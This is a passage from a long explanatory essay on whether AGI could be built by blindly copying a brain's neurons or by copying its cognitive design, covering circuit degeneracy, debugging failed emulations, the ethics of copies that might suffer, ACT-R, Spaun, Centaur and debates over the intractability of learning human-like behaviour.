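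Different combinations of synapse strength and cell excitability can produce the same rhythm, so a copy of a brain may not need exactly the right value everywhere. But this also means that an unusual value isn't evidence of a fault, and that values taken from different animals may not work together. Suppose a rhythm requires the strength of a synapse multiplied by the excitability of the receiving cell to equal 12. One healthy animal has a strength of 2 and an excitability of 6, and another has 6 and 2. A model that uses the averages, 4 and 4, gets 16 and doesn't produce the rhythm.

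It is less certain how widely these circuit properties vary in real lobsters. In *Models wagging the dog*, Nowotny, Szucs and colleagues questioned whether animals build circuits with such different properties. Prinz and colleagues acknowledged that the range might be narrower if they required each circuit to keep working under different neuromodulators. But earlier experiments had found severalfold differences in the electrical properties of the same identified neuron in different animals. In *Compensation for Variable Intrinsic Neuronal Excitability by Circuit-Synaptic Interactions* (2010), Grashow, Brookings and Marder connected living crab neurons to a simulated partner. Neurons that differed in excitability could produce similar rhythms after the researchers adjusted the connections.

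Degeneracy can also hide a mistake in the modelling. *Statistical data assimilation for estimating electrophysiology simultaneously with connectivity* (2017) discusses what to conclude if a fitting procedure returns several sets of values for one circuit. The procedure may be flawed, or the biological circuit may work with any of those sets, and the modeller has no easy way to tell which.

### Would studying the failed copy help?

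A simulated brain is much easier to study than a living one, because researchers can record every neuron and switch off any of them as often as they like. They might therefore hope to build the copy first and work out what its parts do later. Jonas and Kording (2017), in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, tested this hope on a chip engineers already understood completely, the processor in an early Atari games console. They borrowed the idea from the biologist Yuri Lazebnik, who had asked whether his colleagues could repair a broken radio with the methods they used on cells.

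Other people had photographed the chip and traced its wiring, producing a simulation of 3,510 transistors that could run real games. Jonas and Kording applied standard neuroscience methods to the simulation while it started up Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall. First they disabled each transistor in turn by fixing it "on", and checked whether the game still drew its first frame. Disabling any of 1,565 transistors made no difference, and disabling any of 1,560 stopped all three games. Another 186 transistors were each necessary for only one game.

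The transistors that only Donkey Kong needed as it started carry out simple operations, such as adding, but a researcher who didn't know the chip might conclude that they were special Donkey Kong transistors. Other methods were also misleading. Some transistors responded strongly to the brightness of the last pixel on the screen but had no direct role in setting it. Averaging the activity in an area of the chip produced rhythms much like brain waves, which were only a by-product of the computation. A method for tracing influence found some real connections between the chip's modules and missed others. An analysis of all the transistors together identified the chip's clock and the signal for reading and writing memory, but didn't show how the chip processes information.

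Jonas and Kording warn against generalising too freely from chips to brains, and their experiments covered only the start-up of three games. They think the experiments would have worked better if they could have made the chip repeat a single operation. They also say that knowing beforehand that processors contain adders would have let them search for one. Such knowledge is part of what Marr called computational theory, and someone copying blindly does not have it.

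The experiment also supports blind copying in one respect, since the copied wiring ran the games without anyone using a theory of how Donkey Kong works. But the people who copied the chip knew exactly how a transistor works. They also used the layout of the circuit to infer 1,018 further transistors that they couldn't see in their photographs. Someone who didn't know that such chips need these transistors would have left out more than a fifth of the total, and the copy would probably have done nothing.

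Artificial neural networks are another test, because their builders can read every value inside them. *Measuring and Controlling Solution Degeneracy Across Task-Trained Recurrent Neural Networks*, a paper from the Kempner Institute, describes networks with feedback that learned memory and decision-making tasks. Networks that performed equally well often worked very differently inside. If the same is true of brains, a working copy of one person's brain would be an unreliable guide to repairing a faulty copy of another's.

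### What might a scan leave out?

In *8 examples informing my pessimism on uploading without reverse engineering* (2023), Steven Byrnes makes the debugging objection with examples from biology. The first concerns the hormone oxytocin. When a mother suckles her young, certain neurons in the hypothalamus fire together every few minutes and release a pulse of oxytocin that lets the milk flow. Physiologists couldn't explain how the neurons synchronized, because no synapses or electrical junctions linked them.

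Explaining the pulses took about twenty years. A computer model published in 2008 reproduced them, with the neurons releasing chemicals from their dendrites, which normally receive signals. A complete map of the synapses would not have revealed this release. Someone copying only the design could have written a rule to release a pulse every few minutes during suckling.

In another example, an animal that tastes something new and feels sick a few hours later learns to avoid that taste. Researchers found two chemical changes in neurons that begin 15 to 30 minutes after the taste, one lasting until about three hours after it and the other until about eight. A modeller who tests these neurons for a few seconds at a time might get results that make no sense, because they depend on what the animal ate that morning. An AGI doesn't need to avoid bad food, but Byrnes suspects that similar slow changes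 make it easier for people to return to an idea they were thinking about three hours earlier.

He also mentions neurons that store information by changing which genes are active, and glial cells whose gene activity follows a daily cycle. Many receptors set off chains of reactions that can alter almost anything about a cell over almost any length of time. In the thalamus, a relay station deep in the brain, some connections join three neurons rather than two. His last examples are the worm and the lobster's stomach, where researchers knew the wiring and the behaviour they wanted but still couldn't fully reproduce or explain it.

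Byrnes concludes that there may be about as many kinds of low-level component as there are functional circuits. If so, copying the components without understanding the circuits wouldn't save much work. He thinks there can be at most a few thousand functional circuits, because people have only about 20,000 protein-coding genes, which must also specify the rest of the body. But the genes must specify the components too, so the same limit presumably applies to them. Nobody has a good count of either the components or the circuits.

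His main point is that until the simulation behaves correctly, "you just have a bad model and no clue how to fix it." Unless researchers know what gene activity does in a particular part of the brain, they can't judge how serious it is to leave it out, or decide whether to measure it or find a simpler substitute.

Byrnes would also start with a human connectome, but then work out how the brain functions and go back to measure whatever the scan had missed. The resulting program would have parts with meaningful names, such as "value function", filled with numbers from a particular person's brain. It would combine a cognitive-level design with one person's memories and habits. Byrnes says he would like blind copying to work. He argues that a copy of a kind, clever person would be safer if nobody could understand how it worked, because most attempts to modify it would break it.

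The examples are stronger evidence that blind copies would have faults than that those faults would prevent intelligence. Holding a job doesn't require oxytocin pulses, and people can still reason after considerable disturbance to their brain chemistry. But this doesn't help builders whose copy has failed, because they can't tell the harmless omissions from the one that stopped it working.

### Would the copy start as a child?

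The SL4 contributor Safron thought that a copy made without molecular detail would begin as an "AI-child" rather than a functioning adult, and that its builders might be able to bring it up to a modest level of mental functioning. He thought it could well be insane, because a human brain organises itself while the person grows up in a body and experiences the world. The builders would need a detailed model of how brains develop and change.

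An accurate scan of an adult brain would partly avoid this problem, because the brain's connections should already reflect the results of growing up. Safron's warning applies more if the scan records which neurons connect but not the strength of each connection. The copy would then have an adult's wiring without much of what the adult had learned.

Raising such a copy would make debugging extremely slow. If a fault appeared only at the mental age of three, each attempt to fix it would need three simulated years. The 2024 Fudan simulation ran 120 times slower than real time, and at that speed each attempt would take 360 years. The builders would also have to decide whether strange behaviour came from a fault, a bad upbringing or the lack of a normal body.

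A copy might instead start as an adult but be unable to learn. The organiser of the moonshot discussion recalled davidad saying that an upload whose builders hadn't worked out how synapses change might resemble the patient H.M., who couldn't form new memories. It couldn't learn a new job, but a short conversation might not reveal the problem because the copy could answer questions about its past.

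### How could the builders reduce the risk?

Before assembling a human brain, supporters of emulation would test each type of cell separately, giving real neurons and their models the same inputs and comparing the outputs. This would catch many faults before they became mixed up with others. But degeneracy limits what such tests show. According to *Neuromodulation supports robust rhythmic pattern transitions in degenerate central pattern generators* (2026), neurons with very different internal properties can behave alike in isolation and then react very differently to the same disturbance. Modellers therefore have to test cells under many conditions and, if Byrnes is right about slow changes, over many hours.

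The next step is to test small pieces of tissue. Organoids are tiny clumps of human brain cells grown in a laboratory, and some are thin enough for a microscope to record the whole clump while it is alive. Researchers could then slice and scan the clump, build a model from the scan alone, and see whether the model reproduces the recorded activity. The participants in the moonshot discussion knew of nobody who was trying this. One of them noted that an organoid doesn't do anything in particular, so there is no behaviour to check, whereas a copied worm could be tested on what the original had learned about finding food.

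Sandberg suggested a test that needs no tissue. Engineers would write an artificial network that performs a known calculation, disguise it as biological neurons, fold it into an imaginary piece of brain and simulate a scan of it. Other engineers would then try to recover the original network from the scan. Since the original is known, any failure must come from the scanning or the reconstruction. The test could find many mistakes in the process, but it can't reveal a biological mechanism that nobody thought to include.

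Starting with small animals, as Zanichelli and colleagues recommend, would show builders which faults to expect and which fixes had worked. For example, people who copy larger brains now know to look for electrical junctions and overactive synapses, which both caused trouble in the fly. But the worm is a discouraging first step, and no animal brain could confirm that a human copy's language circuits were correct.

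If a neuron-level copy does not work, the most useful step is probably to compare it with recordings of the same brain. Beiran and Litwin-Kumar (2025) tested this approach on pairs of artificial networks in *Prediction of neural activity in connectome-constrained recurrent networks*. A "teacher" network stood for the real brain. A "student" network had the same wiring but unknown cell and synapse properties, and the researchers trained it to reproduce the teacher's activity. The wiring alone often wasn't enough to determine how the student would behave, but adding recordings from a small subset of the teacher's neurons could bring the two networks' activity into line.

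This weakens the halving argument for recording every neuron. Researchers can also use the theory to estimate which neurons would be most informative to record. Choosing those with the most connections might not work. The Transmitter describes a worm study in which the neurons with the most physical connections were mostly not the ones with the most functional connections. But in Beiran and Litwin-Kumar's networks, the wiring was exactly right, and the researchers had already allowed for the properties the student was missing. A brain copy may have wiring errors and may also lack properties that its builders haven't allowed for.

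The available recordings also cover only a small part of a brain. *Pretraining of Embodied Recurrent Networks Bridges the Gap* reports that researchers have matched activity with wiring for nearly 12,000 excitatory neurons in the MICrONS mouse data. That is about one in 6,000 of a mouse's neurons. Builders copying a human brain could not make any missing recordings after the donor had died.

It also helps to know what a circuit is for. *Connectome-constrained networks predict neural activity across the fly visual system* (Lappalainen, Tschopp and colleagues, 2024) describes the fly model that learned its missing values from a motion task. The model's predictions agreed with measurements from 26 studies. A commenter on Byrnes's post would go further and train a network to reproduce a whole mouse's behaviour, leaving out most of the biology. Training would then replace much of the search for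 faults. The network might be useful, but it would not copy the mouse's neurons, and it could still go wrong in situations it wasn't trained on.

So these methods should find most faults of the kinds people have already thought of, and they may make a working blind copy possible if those are the only faults. If something else is missing, the builders will have to find out what that part of the brain does, and the copy will no longer be entirely blind.

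### The risk of making something that suffers

Repeated trials on a faulty copy might harm it. Nobody knows whether a simulated brain could be conscious, but people who expect a working copy to have feelings can't easily rule them out in a copy that nearly works. Safron called the ethics of emulation questionable.

A computer running a faulty copy could in principle produce intense fear or pain. The copy might be unable to report it if a fault between its language areas and its simulated mouth prevented it from speaking. Someone who understood the brain's pain and fear systems could watch them for unusual activity, or switch them off before the trial. Builders who had avoided learning what the parts do would be unable to tell from the simulation's numbers whether the copy was afraid or in pain.

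Good recordings would let the builders do most debugging on small groups of neurons, which are less likely to be conscious. Because those recordings are lacking, the builders must run the whole brain again and again, and each run might create a new conscious being and then end it. Starting with worms and flies reduces the danger, but the work has to reach mammals eventually, and mice can certainly suffer.

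When another commenter on Byrnes's post raised the possibility of simulations being tortured endlessly, Byrnes replied that a sadist could do this. But he thought most emulations would do economically useful work, and would probably do it better when they felt fairly good. This argument doesn't extend to defective emulations, because they do no useful work and their owners therefore have no commercial reason to notice how they feel.

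Alan Jasanoff of MIT's McGovern Institute asks how a virtual consciousness could escape virtual versions of suffering and death. Catherine Liang, a doctoral student there, sees great promise in uploading but thinks it would be terrible if people went ahead without knowing what it would lead to.

A volunteer can consent to having their brain scanned after death, but this solves only part of the problem, because the copy would live through any failed trials. The copy might remember agreeing to the trials but be too confused to ask anyone to stop.

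## Could the brain's design be copied at the cognitive level?

People who want to copy only the brain's design leave out the cells, so they don't have to worry about missing hormones or electrical junctions. But they do need a description of the mind precise enough to run as a program. In Muehlhauser's interview *Ken Hayworth on brain emulation prospects*, the neuroscientist Kenneth Hayworth traced the search for such a description to a 1973 complaint by Allen Newell, a founder of AI. Newell thought psychologists were testing one small hypothesis after another without putting the results together. He wanted a single working theory that would explain all the experiments, and he proposed building it from if-then rules.

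Newell's own attempt became an architecture called Soar. Hayworth thinks the best current theory of this kind is ACT-R, which the psychologist John Anderson and his colleagues developed at Carnegie Mellon University.

### How ACT-R works

ACT-R divides the mind into modules that work at the same time. Most modules have a buffer, a small workspace that holds one item, and the rest of the system can access only what is in the buffers. Anderson's group has proposed a brain region for each module.

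| Module | What its buffer holds | Proposed brain region |
|---|---|---|
| Visual | The object the person is attending to | Fusiform gyrus, on the underside of the brain |
| Goal | The current aim and the stage reached | Anterior cingulate cortex |
| Imaginal | Partial results, such as a half-solved equation | Posterior parietal cortex |
| Declarative memory | The fact just recalled | Lateral inferior prefrontal cortex |
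| Manual | The hand movement under way | Motor cortex |
| Procedural | None of its own, since it reads the other buffers and applies rules | Caudate nucleus, deep in the brain |

Similar modules handle hearing and speech. Declarative memory stores facts as "chunks", such as the fact that the Japanese word *inu* means "dog". The procedural module stores skills as production rules, each with a condition and an action.

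The modules work together in a repeating cycle. The procedural module compares every rule's condition with the contents of the buffers. If several rules match, it picks the one with the highest utility, a number that includes some random noise and rises when using the rule leads to reward. The chosen rule then changes a buffer or sends a request to a module. This takes 50 milliseconds, and only one rule can act in each cycle.

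Suppose someone learning Japanese sees *inu* on a screen and has to type the English word. In ACT-R, the goal buffer holds "translate" and the visual buffer holds *inu*. A rule that matches both sends declarative memory a request for a word pair containing *inu*. When the pair arrives in the memory buffer, a second rule matches and makes the manual module type "dog". After enough practice, ACT-R merges the two rules into one that types "dog" when *inu* appears, without retrieving the pair from memory. This is one of its explanations for why people get faster at things they do often.

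### The memory equation

How long the memory takes to arrive depends on its activation. Most of that comes from how often and how recently the person has met the item:

B = ln(t₁^−0.5 + t₂^−0.5 + t₃^−0.5 + …)

Each t is the number of seconds since one encounter. If the learner encountered the pair 1, 4 and 9 seconds ago, the three terms are 1, 0.5 and 0.333. They add up to 1.833, and the natural logarithm of that is about 0.61.

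In ACT-R, retrieval takes F × e^−B seconds if context and noise are ignored. With F set to 1, retrieving the pair takes 0.55 seconds. The two rules add a tenth of a second, so the answer should come after about 0.65 seconds, plus the time needed to read and type. If another ten seconds pass without practice, the encounters are 11, 14 and 19 seconds old, so B falls to −0.23 and retrieval takes 1.25 seconds. Modellers adjust F to fit the data, but the second retrieval should take 2.3 times as long as the first whatever value they choose.

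The equation also predicts forgetting. If a memory needs an activation above zero to be retrieved and the noise setting is 0.25, the chance of recalling the pair drops from about 92% to 29% over those ten seconds.

Anderson and Lael Schooler proposed an explanation for this shape in 1991. They counted how often words recurred in newspaper headlines, speech to children and email. The longer a word had gone unused, the less likely it was to appear, and the decline looked much like the curve of human forgetting. Memory may therefore keep information available in proportion to how likely a person is to need it. This proposal is a computational theory of memory in Marr's sense.

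To test such predictions, researchers have people study word pairs at controlled intervals, then record which ones they recall and how quickly. These tests showed that people generally remember better when they spread out their practice, but the equation can predict the opposite. Suppose two people last studied a word 100 seconds ago. One had first studied it 1 second earlier, and the other 100 seconds earlier. The equation predicts a stronger memory for the first person, because that person's first encounter was more recent. In 2005 Philip Pavlik and Anderson used Japanese-English pairs to develop a correction, in which an encounter fades faster if the memory was already strong when it happened.

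Modellers can also test ACT-R with brain scans. A model specifies when each module is busy. Because blood flow in a brain region rises a few seconds after the region becomes active, researchers can use those times to predict the scanner's signal. Hayworth cites *A Central Circuit of the Mind*, a 2008 paper by Anderson and three colleagues, as an example. He finds the result intriguing because ACT-R's developers had spent many years on their models without using brain-scan data.

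Hayworth regards the split between facts and skills as ACT-R's central prediction. Soar originally stored everything as rules, which he thinks is why psychologists lost interest in it. The amnesic patient H.M. could get better at a new skill without remembering that he had practised it, which is evidence for the split.

Modellers can write the rules for a particular task quite freely, but they can't change the 50 milliseconds to suit their data. Hayworth thinks such shared settings have become a significant constraint. Even so, ACT-R is only a framework. An ACT-R model of reading can parse sentences only because somebody has supplied its first rules and facts. Someone using ACT-R to build an AGI would need another source for the enormous amount an adult knows.

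### Hayworth's guide for emulators

Hayworth would get that knowledge from a scanned brain. He wants to upload particular people, so strictly speaking he proposes a neural-level copy. But he uses ACT-R to work out what a scan has to preserve, and in his research he tries to show how neural circuits could implement ACT-R's symbols and rules.

Hayworth's view conflicts with that of Anders Sandberg, who, according to Muehlhauser, expects emulators to succeed by modelling low-level brain function in exact detail. Hayworth accepts that this is possible in principle but seriously doubts it will happen that way. He says philosophers prefer the argument with the fewest assumptions, whereas engineers need the field's best theories.

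Hayworth gives a deliberately controversial example. Some cells in the cortex inhibit their neighbours, which limits how many can be active at once. He doubts that an emulation will model these cells in detail, because a program can enforce the limit directly. For example, a rule allowing only the most active tenth of its Kenyon cells to fire would have stopped the simulated fly's smell circuit from overreacting. But the programmer would need to know the right percentage and be sure that the inhibitory cells do nothing else important. Hayworth expects scientists to have settled such questions well before anyone can scan a human brain at the necessary resolution.

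The disagreement is partly about which mistake would be worse. Sandberg's approach wastes money if it records something useless, but if Hayworth relies on a wrong theory, the scan may miss something essential, and nobody can scan the same brain again. Muehlhauser pointed out that ACT-R didn't seem to appear in the 1,100 pages of a new handbook of cognitive neuroscience. Hayworth replied that more than a thousand publications used or discussed it, but agreed that most neuroscientists he had met had never heard of it. He also said that ACT-R's developers had abandoned their original method of matching rules because it was untenable given what is known about neural networks. The change shows that they respond to evidence from the brain, but a scan designed around the old version would have been based on a mistake.

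### Byrnes's case for copying only the learning

Steven Byrnes would let the machine acquire its own knowledge. In *Building brain-inspired AGI is infinitely easier than understanding the brain*, he proposes copying the brain's main learning algorithms and data structures, but not its spiking neurons. He doubts that anyone will soon untangle every brain circuit, partly because of a 1996 experiment in which Adrian Thompson used simulated evolution to produce an electronic circuit of just 37 logic gates. The circuit worked, but it used some transistors as something other than on-off switches and relied on stray electrical effects between components. It also behaved differently on supposedly identical chips.

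Byrnes argues that a useful function must be much simpler than its implementation. If a brain circuit helps an animal, it does so by exploiting some regularity in the world, so people should be able to work out what the circuit does and write ordinary code to do the same thing. If an AGI needed a rhythm like the one in the lobster's stomach, a single line of Python could produce it, even if no one had explained how the lobster's neurons work.

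He is most confident about the neocortex, which he describes as a fairly uniform machine that learns to predict events and choose actions that bring reward. He is much less confident about the brainstem and hypothalamus, where an instinct might help in 500 situations and do harm in 499 others, with no tidy reason for its exact form. He concludes that the principles of human intelligence will be far easier to understand than the nervous system of a 100-neuron worm, because researchers who study intelligence know which abilities they want to explain, such as conversation and invention, while someone trying to explain the whole worm has to account for every quirk that ever helped it survive.

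The essay *The Brain as a Universal Learning Machine* describes evidence that the cortex learns most of what it does. In 2000, researchers reported rewiring newborn ferrets so that signals from the eyes reached the cortex that normally handles sound. This region developed cells tuned to visual edges, as the visual cortex does, and the ferrets could use it to see, though not as well as normal. Some blind people who find their way by making clicks and listening for the echoes process these sounds largely in what would normally be visual cortex.

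The essay also argues that genes can specify every connection in a brain of a thousand neurons, but not in a large one. The human genome has about 3.1 billion letters, worth two bits each. Even if it did nothing but specify connections in the neocortex, it would hold only one bit for every 26,000 synapses there. Most of the detail must therefore come from learning and from growth rules that the body reuses. If so, what Byrnes wants to copy is fairly compact, but it may still be hard to find.

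The opposing view is that evolution equipped the mind with many specialised programs, such as those for recognising faces and choosing mates. Brain areas with the same functions sit in nearly the same places in everyone, which seems to support this view. The essay responds that each area may simply learn from whatever signals reach it. The ferret experiments support that response for early vision, but they don't show that general learning produces grammar or social judgement. Byrnes thinks humans have many innate social instincts, which will be hard to understand. He doesn't think an AGI needs them, but he believes understanding them would be very helpful for making one with good values.

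The weakest step in Byrnes's argument is the claim that anything useful must have a readable explanation. Artificial neural networks do many useful things that nobody can yet rewrite as ordinary code. But people wrote the short algorithms that trained those networks, and Byrnes wants to copy the brain's learning algorithm. He believes people already roughly understand how the neocortex learns, but he calls this a "not-terribly-justified gut feeling" and acknowledges that many neuroscientists expect the study of the brain to take centuries.

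### Loosemore's template

Richard Loosemore would copy more of the mind than Byrnes would. In his 2007 paper, he recommended keeping an AGI as close as possible to the human cognitive system because he believed nobody could calculate in advance which departures from it would be harmless. Byrnes can leave out whatever seems unrelated to learning, but in Loosemore's view a feature that looks like a quirk may be part of what makes the rest work.

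Copying the brain's design at the cognitive level requires a better account of human cognition than psychologists have. In *The Complex Cognitive Systems Manifesto*, Loosemore (2013) argues that psychologists are wrong to seek the best model of one aspect of the mind, such as word recognition, and then the best model of another, as they usually do. He thinks models chosen separately will never combine into a unified theory.

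Loosemore wants researchers to write programs that generate large families of models with adjustable settings. A framework, meaning a rough draft of a theory of the whole mind, would hold the families together. Researchers would then look for combinations that satisfy as many of the constraints between the models as possible. He describes one framework based on a generalised form of connectionism, the approach that explains thinking through networks of simple units. He says the method will need a new class of software tools, much like those he asked for on the SL4 list in 2005.

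Loosemore and Anderson both want a theory of the whole mind, but Anderson's group commits to one architecture, ACT-R, and revises it when an experiment contradicts it. This approach has produced decades of results that other people can check. If Loosemore is right, though, revising ACT-R one experiment at a time could produce a design that fits every laboratory task but still differs from the mind's.

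### Do the architectures agree?

If researchers who start from different assumptions arrive at the same design, it is more likely to be right. In 2017 John Laird, Christian Lebiere and Paul Rosenbloom, who had worked on Soar, ACT-R and the newer Sigma, published what they believed the three architectures had in common, now called the Common Model of Cognition. Its five parts are perception, movement, working memory, long-term memory for facts and long-term memory for skills. Working memory connects the others, and thought proceeds in steps of about 50 milliseconds.

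The three architectures do agree, but they weren't developed independently. Soar and ACT-R both descend from Newell's work on production rules, and their developers had read each other's papers for decades.

Andrea Stocco and colleagues, including the model's three originators, published a more direct test in 2021. They used brain scans of 200 people doing seven kinds of task, including gambling, understanding stories and judging emotions in faces. They matched each part of the Common Model to a brain region and used the model's connections to predict which regions influence which. They compared the model with six other designs, three in which information moves up a hierarchy and three in which one central region connects to all the others. The Common Model explained the data best in every task.

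This is good evidence that the five parts correspond to something in the brain, but the Common Model was compared with only six alternatives. The scanner took an image about every 0.7 seconds, long enough for a mind working in 50-millisecond steps to complete about 14 steps. So the scans could show that working memory influences the region for skills, but not whether that region contains if-then rules. A programmer with only the Common Model would know roughly which parts to build and how to connect them, but would still have to invent most of what happens inside each part.

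### Spaun, a design built from simulated neurons

Hayworth said that the link between cognitive models and neural networks was one of the weakest in the science of the mind. Chris Eliasmith's group at the University of Waterloo had tried to connect the two in 2012 with Spaun, a model of 2.5 million simulated neurons. The blog Conscious Entities describes it as an eye and a hand. The eye sees digits on a grid of 28 by 28 pixels, and the hand draws the answers. Spaun can do eight tasks, such as copying a digit, recalling a list and continuing a number sequence from an intelligence test, and it can switch between them at any time.

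Spaun's designers decided which modules it should have and what each should calculate, rather than scanning a brain, and software then worked out how to connect the neurons. Each group of neurons represents a list of numbers through its pattern of firing. To make one group pass the sum of two numbers to the next, for example, the software searches for the connection strengths that give the smallest average squared error. Spaun also uses "semantic pointers", short lists of numbers that summarise longer ones. A pointer can stand for a handwritten digit while Spaun reasons about it, and Spaun can partly unpack the pointer to draw the digit.

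Spaun makes some human-like errors, such as recalling the beginning and end of a list better than the middle. It shows that spiking neurons can carry out the sort of symbol manipulation that ACT-R assumes. It is much weaker evidence that the brain does it this way, because the same software can connect neurons to perform a very wide range of calculations, including those of a completely different design. As a commenter on Conscious Entities objected, the software set the connection strengths with a standard mathematical procedure, and the model doesn't explain in a biologically plausible way how a brain would acquire them.

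Spaun also cannot learn a new task on its own beyond its original eight. It can learn which of several options gives the most reward, but only because its designers included that task. As with an ACT-R model, people therefore have to supply most of the knowledge.

### Does predicting choices reveal the design?

In July 2025, Marcel Binz, Eric Schulz and colleagues described a model called Centaur in *Nature*. It is a version of Llama 3.1, Meta's 70-billion-parameter language model, which already contained knowledge of a very wide range of tasks. The researchers trained it further on written records of 160 psychology experiments, in which more than 60,000 people had made over 10 million choices. When they tested it on people whose choices were not in the training data, in nearly every case it predicted those choices better than the models psychologists had designed for particular experiments.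 It also did well when the researchers changed an experiment's cover story or structure.

Centaur uses the architecture of Llama, a language model, and was not designed to include working memory, production rules or any other component from a theory of the mind. Fitting human choices is not enough to reveal the mind's design, because if it were, Centaur's fit would suggest that people think like a language model.

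Jeffrey Bowers of the University of Bristol and colleagues called Centaur a model without a theory. They found that it could repeat a list of 256 digits, whereas most people manage about seven. This limit on human memory is well known, and a copy of the mind's design ought to show it without special instructions. Wei Liu and Nai Ding of Zhejiang University replaced the description of a task with an instruction to always choose one particular answer. Centaur often kept giving the answers that suited the original task, which suggests that it had partly learned patterns in the records rather than how people follow instructions.

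As a partial answer, Binz and Schulz's group used Centaur to find choices that were predictable but that an existing theory failed to explain. This helped them write a simple, readable theory that predicted the choices about as well as Centaur did. Used this way, Centaur shows where a theory of the mind is incomplete but doesn't serve as the theory itself. Iris van Rooij, a cognitive scientist at Radboud University, is more critical of the trend. She writes that overhyped AI appeals to psychologists because it promises to produce candidate theories automatically.

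Models designed by psychologists have the same problem in a milder form. In 1966 Saul Sternberg showed people a few digits and then asked whether a given digit had been among them. Each extra digit added about 38 milliseconds to the time they took to answer. He concluded that people check their memory one item at a time. But James Townsend later showed that a mind checking all the items at once would slow down in the same way if the items had to share a limited capacity. Anderson himself argued in 1978 that behaviour alone couldn't settle whether people think in pictures or in something more like sentences, because a theory that assumes a different format can predict the same behaviour if it also assumes a suitably different process.

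In *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science*, van Rooij, Guest and colleagues (2024) use sorting to illustrate the general difficulty. A computer can sort a list by swapping neighbouring items until nothing is out of place, or by inserting each item where it belongs, and the finished list doesn't reveal which method the computer used. They add that any finite set of observations fits infinitely many theories of what a system is doing. Researchers can still rule out some theories, such as those that would require calculations no brain could finish in time.

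Even perfect data on behaviour might not be enough to work out the brain's cognitive design. In *How Hard is Cognitive Science?*, Patricia Rich and three colleagues show that inferring the process underlying behaviour is intractable even with complete, error-free observations, meaning that the work grows impossibly fast as the problem gets bigger. They also show that no program can solve some versions of the problem. Against Professional Philosophy summarises the paper in *intractability in cognitive science further problems for mechanism* (2025).

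Misidentifying the brain's cognitive design matters less to someone building an AGI than to a psychologist, because a different design can still produce the right result, just as different sorting methods can produce the same sorted list. But two designs that agree on every laboratory task can behave differently on untested tasks, and an AGI would face many of those.

### Is learning a human-like mind intractable?

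Van Rooij and colleagues go on to claim a mathematical proof that nobody can build human-like or human-level AI in practice by learning from data. They imagine an engineer, Dr. Ingenia, who can draw as many examples as she likes from a distribution D. Each example pairs a situation with something a person might do in it. She has to find a program A, no longer than some limit K, that meets this condition:

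Pr[A(s) ∈ Bₛ] ≥ |Bₛ| / |B| + ε(n)

Here s is a situation described by n binary digits, B is the set of all possible behaviours, and Bₛ contains those a person might show in that situation. The fraction is the success rate of random guessing. If a person might show any of 4 behaviours out of 16, guessing works a quarter of the time. The program must beat guessing by a margin ε, which may shrink as n grows, but no faster than one over some fixed power of n. If the margin is 1/n² and n is 100, the program need only beat guessing by a hundredth of a percentage point.

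The other assumptions also favour the engineer:

- Thinking is a form of computation, and a program that meets the condition exists.
- The data contain no errors or bias.
- She may use any method, including ones nobody has invented yet.
- She needs to succeed only with a small probability, which may also shrink as n grows.

The proof works by contradiction, using a problem called Perfect-vs-Chance, which Shuichi Hirahara proved intractable in 2022 under standard assumptions. The input is a collection of examples, each a string of n binary digits labelled 0 or 1. The task is to decide which of two cases holds, given a guarantee that one does. Either a short, fast program predicts every label, or no program of that length does noticeably better than tossing a coin.

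Suppose Dr. Ingenia had a fast learning method. Somebody could feed it the examples from Perfect-vs-Chance, treating the strings as situations and the labels as human behaviour. They would run it several times, test each resulting program on fresh examples and keep the best. If that program beat chance, a perfect predictor must exist, and otherwise it almost certainly doesn't. This procedure would solve Perfect-vs-Chance quickly, but that problem has no fast solution, so van Rooij and colleagues conclude that no fast learning method exists.

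They draw the very strong conclusion that any AI built in the next few decades will be a "decoy" that behaves unlike a person in a vast number of situations. They also argue that building the mind one part at a time won't help, because a fast way to model memory, language and the other parts, and then join them, would be a fast way to model the whole. If they are right, the result would rule out both today's machine learning and a cognitive-level copy learned from human behaviour.

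Michael Guerzhoy, a computer scientist at the University of Toronto, replied in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible* (2024) that the proof changes the meaning of D halfway through. He accepts that no method can quickly learn every possible D. But Dr. Ingenia only needs a method that works on human behaviour, which is highly structured. Human chess moves, for example, follow the rules of chess. A method that works on human behaviour might fail completely on the examples from Perfect-vs-Chance, and then there would be no contradiction.

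He shows the problem by replacing "human behaviour" with other tasks. The same argument would prove that no program can learn to categorise the photographs in ImageNet, a well-known collection, though programs have done so successfully since 2012. It would even prove that no program can learn to tell dark images from bright ones.

Van Rooij and colleagues do limit D to distributions that a fast process can generate, and the brain is presumably such a process. Guerzhoy answers that these distributions still include the output of cryptographic functions, which engineers design to look random, and that nobody has shown that human behaviour resembles such output. He also considers a possible repair to the argument, which is that people can follow algorithms, so some human behaviour may be as hard to learn as the hardest algorithm. But people can't hold much in their heads and often write down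 intermediate steps, and if the data include those steps, learning may become much easier.

The objection seems right. The theorem shows that some behaviour is intractable to learn, but it gives no reason to think that human behaviour is. Guerzhoy doesn't claim to have proved that it isn't. The same question applies to Rich and colleagues' result, because a problem can be intractable in general but manageable for the one kind of mind psychologists want to understand.

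*Taxonomizing Arguments for Language Model Skepticism* (Guerzhoy, 2026) raises a further objection. Proofs of this kind assume that certain problems have no fast solution, which most computer scientists believe but nobody has proved. Physical processes on Earth produced creatures that use language, so if producing such creatures is intractable, either that assumption is false or something extraordinarily unlikely happened. This gives engineers only limited reassurance, because evolution had billions of years and didn't learn from records of human behaviour.

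What a learner assumes before it sees any data, which researchers call its inductive bias, matters a great deal. Children learn to talk and reason from far less text than a language model reads, so the human brain evidently starts with a suitable bias. Byrnes in effect proposes copying it. Something similar has already worked on a small scale. The networks that first did well on ImageNet look for the same small patterns everywhere in an image, an idea that Kunihiko Fukushima borrowed around 1980 from studies of the visual cortex. By 2020, however, networks without that built-in assumption could do as well if trained on many more images.

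## What happens when a cognitive-level copy does not work?

The builders of a cognitive-level copy gave each part a job, so when the copy fails they can look for a part that isn't doing its job. The builders of a blind copy can't do this because they don't know what each part does. Suppose an ACT-R model that has been taught some Japanese is shown *inu* (dog) and types "cat". Its builders can stop the program and read the buffers. If the visual buffer holds *inu* but the memory buffer pairs it with "cat", the model read the word correctly but either stored or retrieved the wrong meaning. If the memory buffer holds the right pair, the builders should check the rule that chose the answer and the module that typed it.

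They can also compare the copy with living people. Psychologists can give a new task to any number of volunteers and see where the copy behaves differently, whereas a blind copy has only one original, which the scan destroys. But they can only compare behaviour, because nobody can read a volunteer's buffers.

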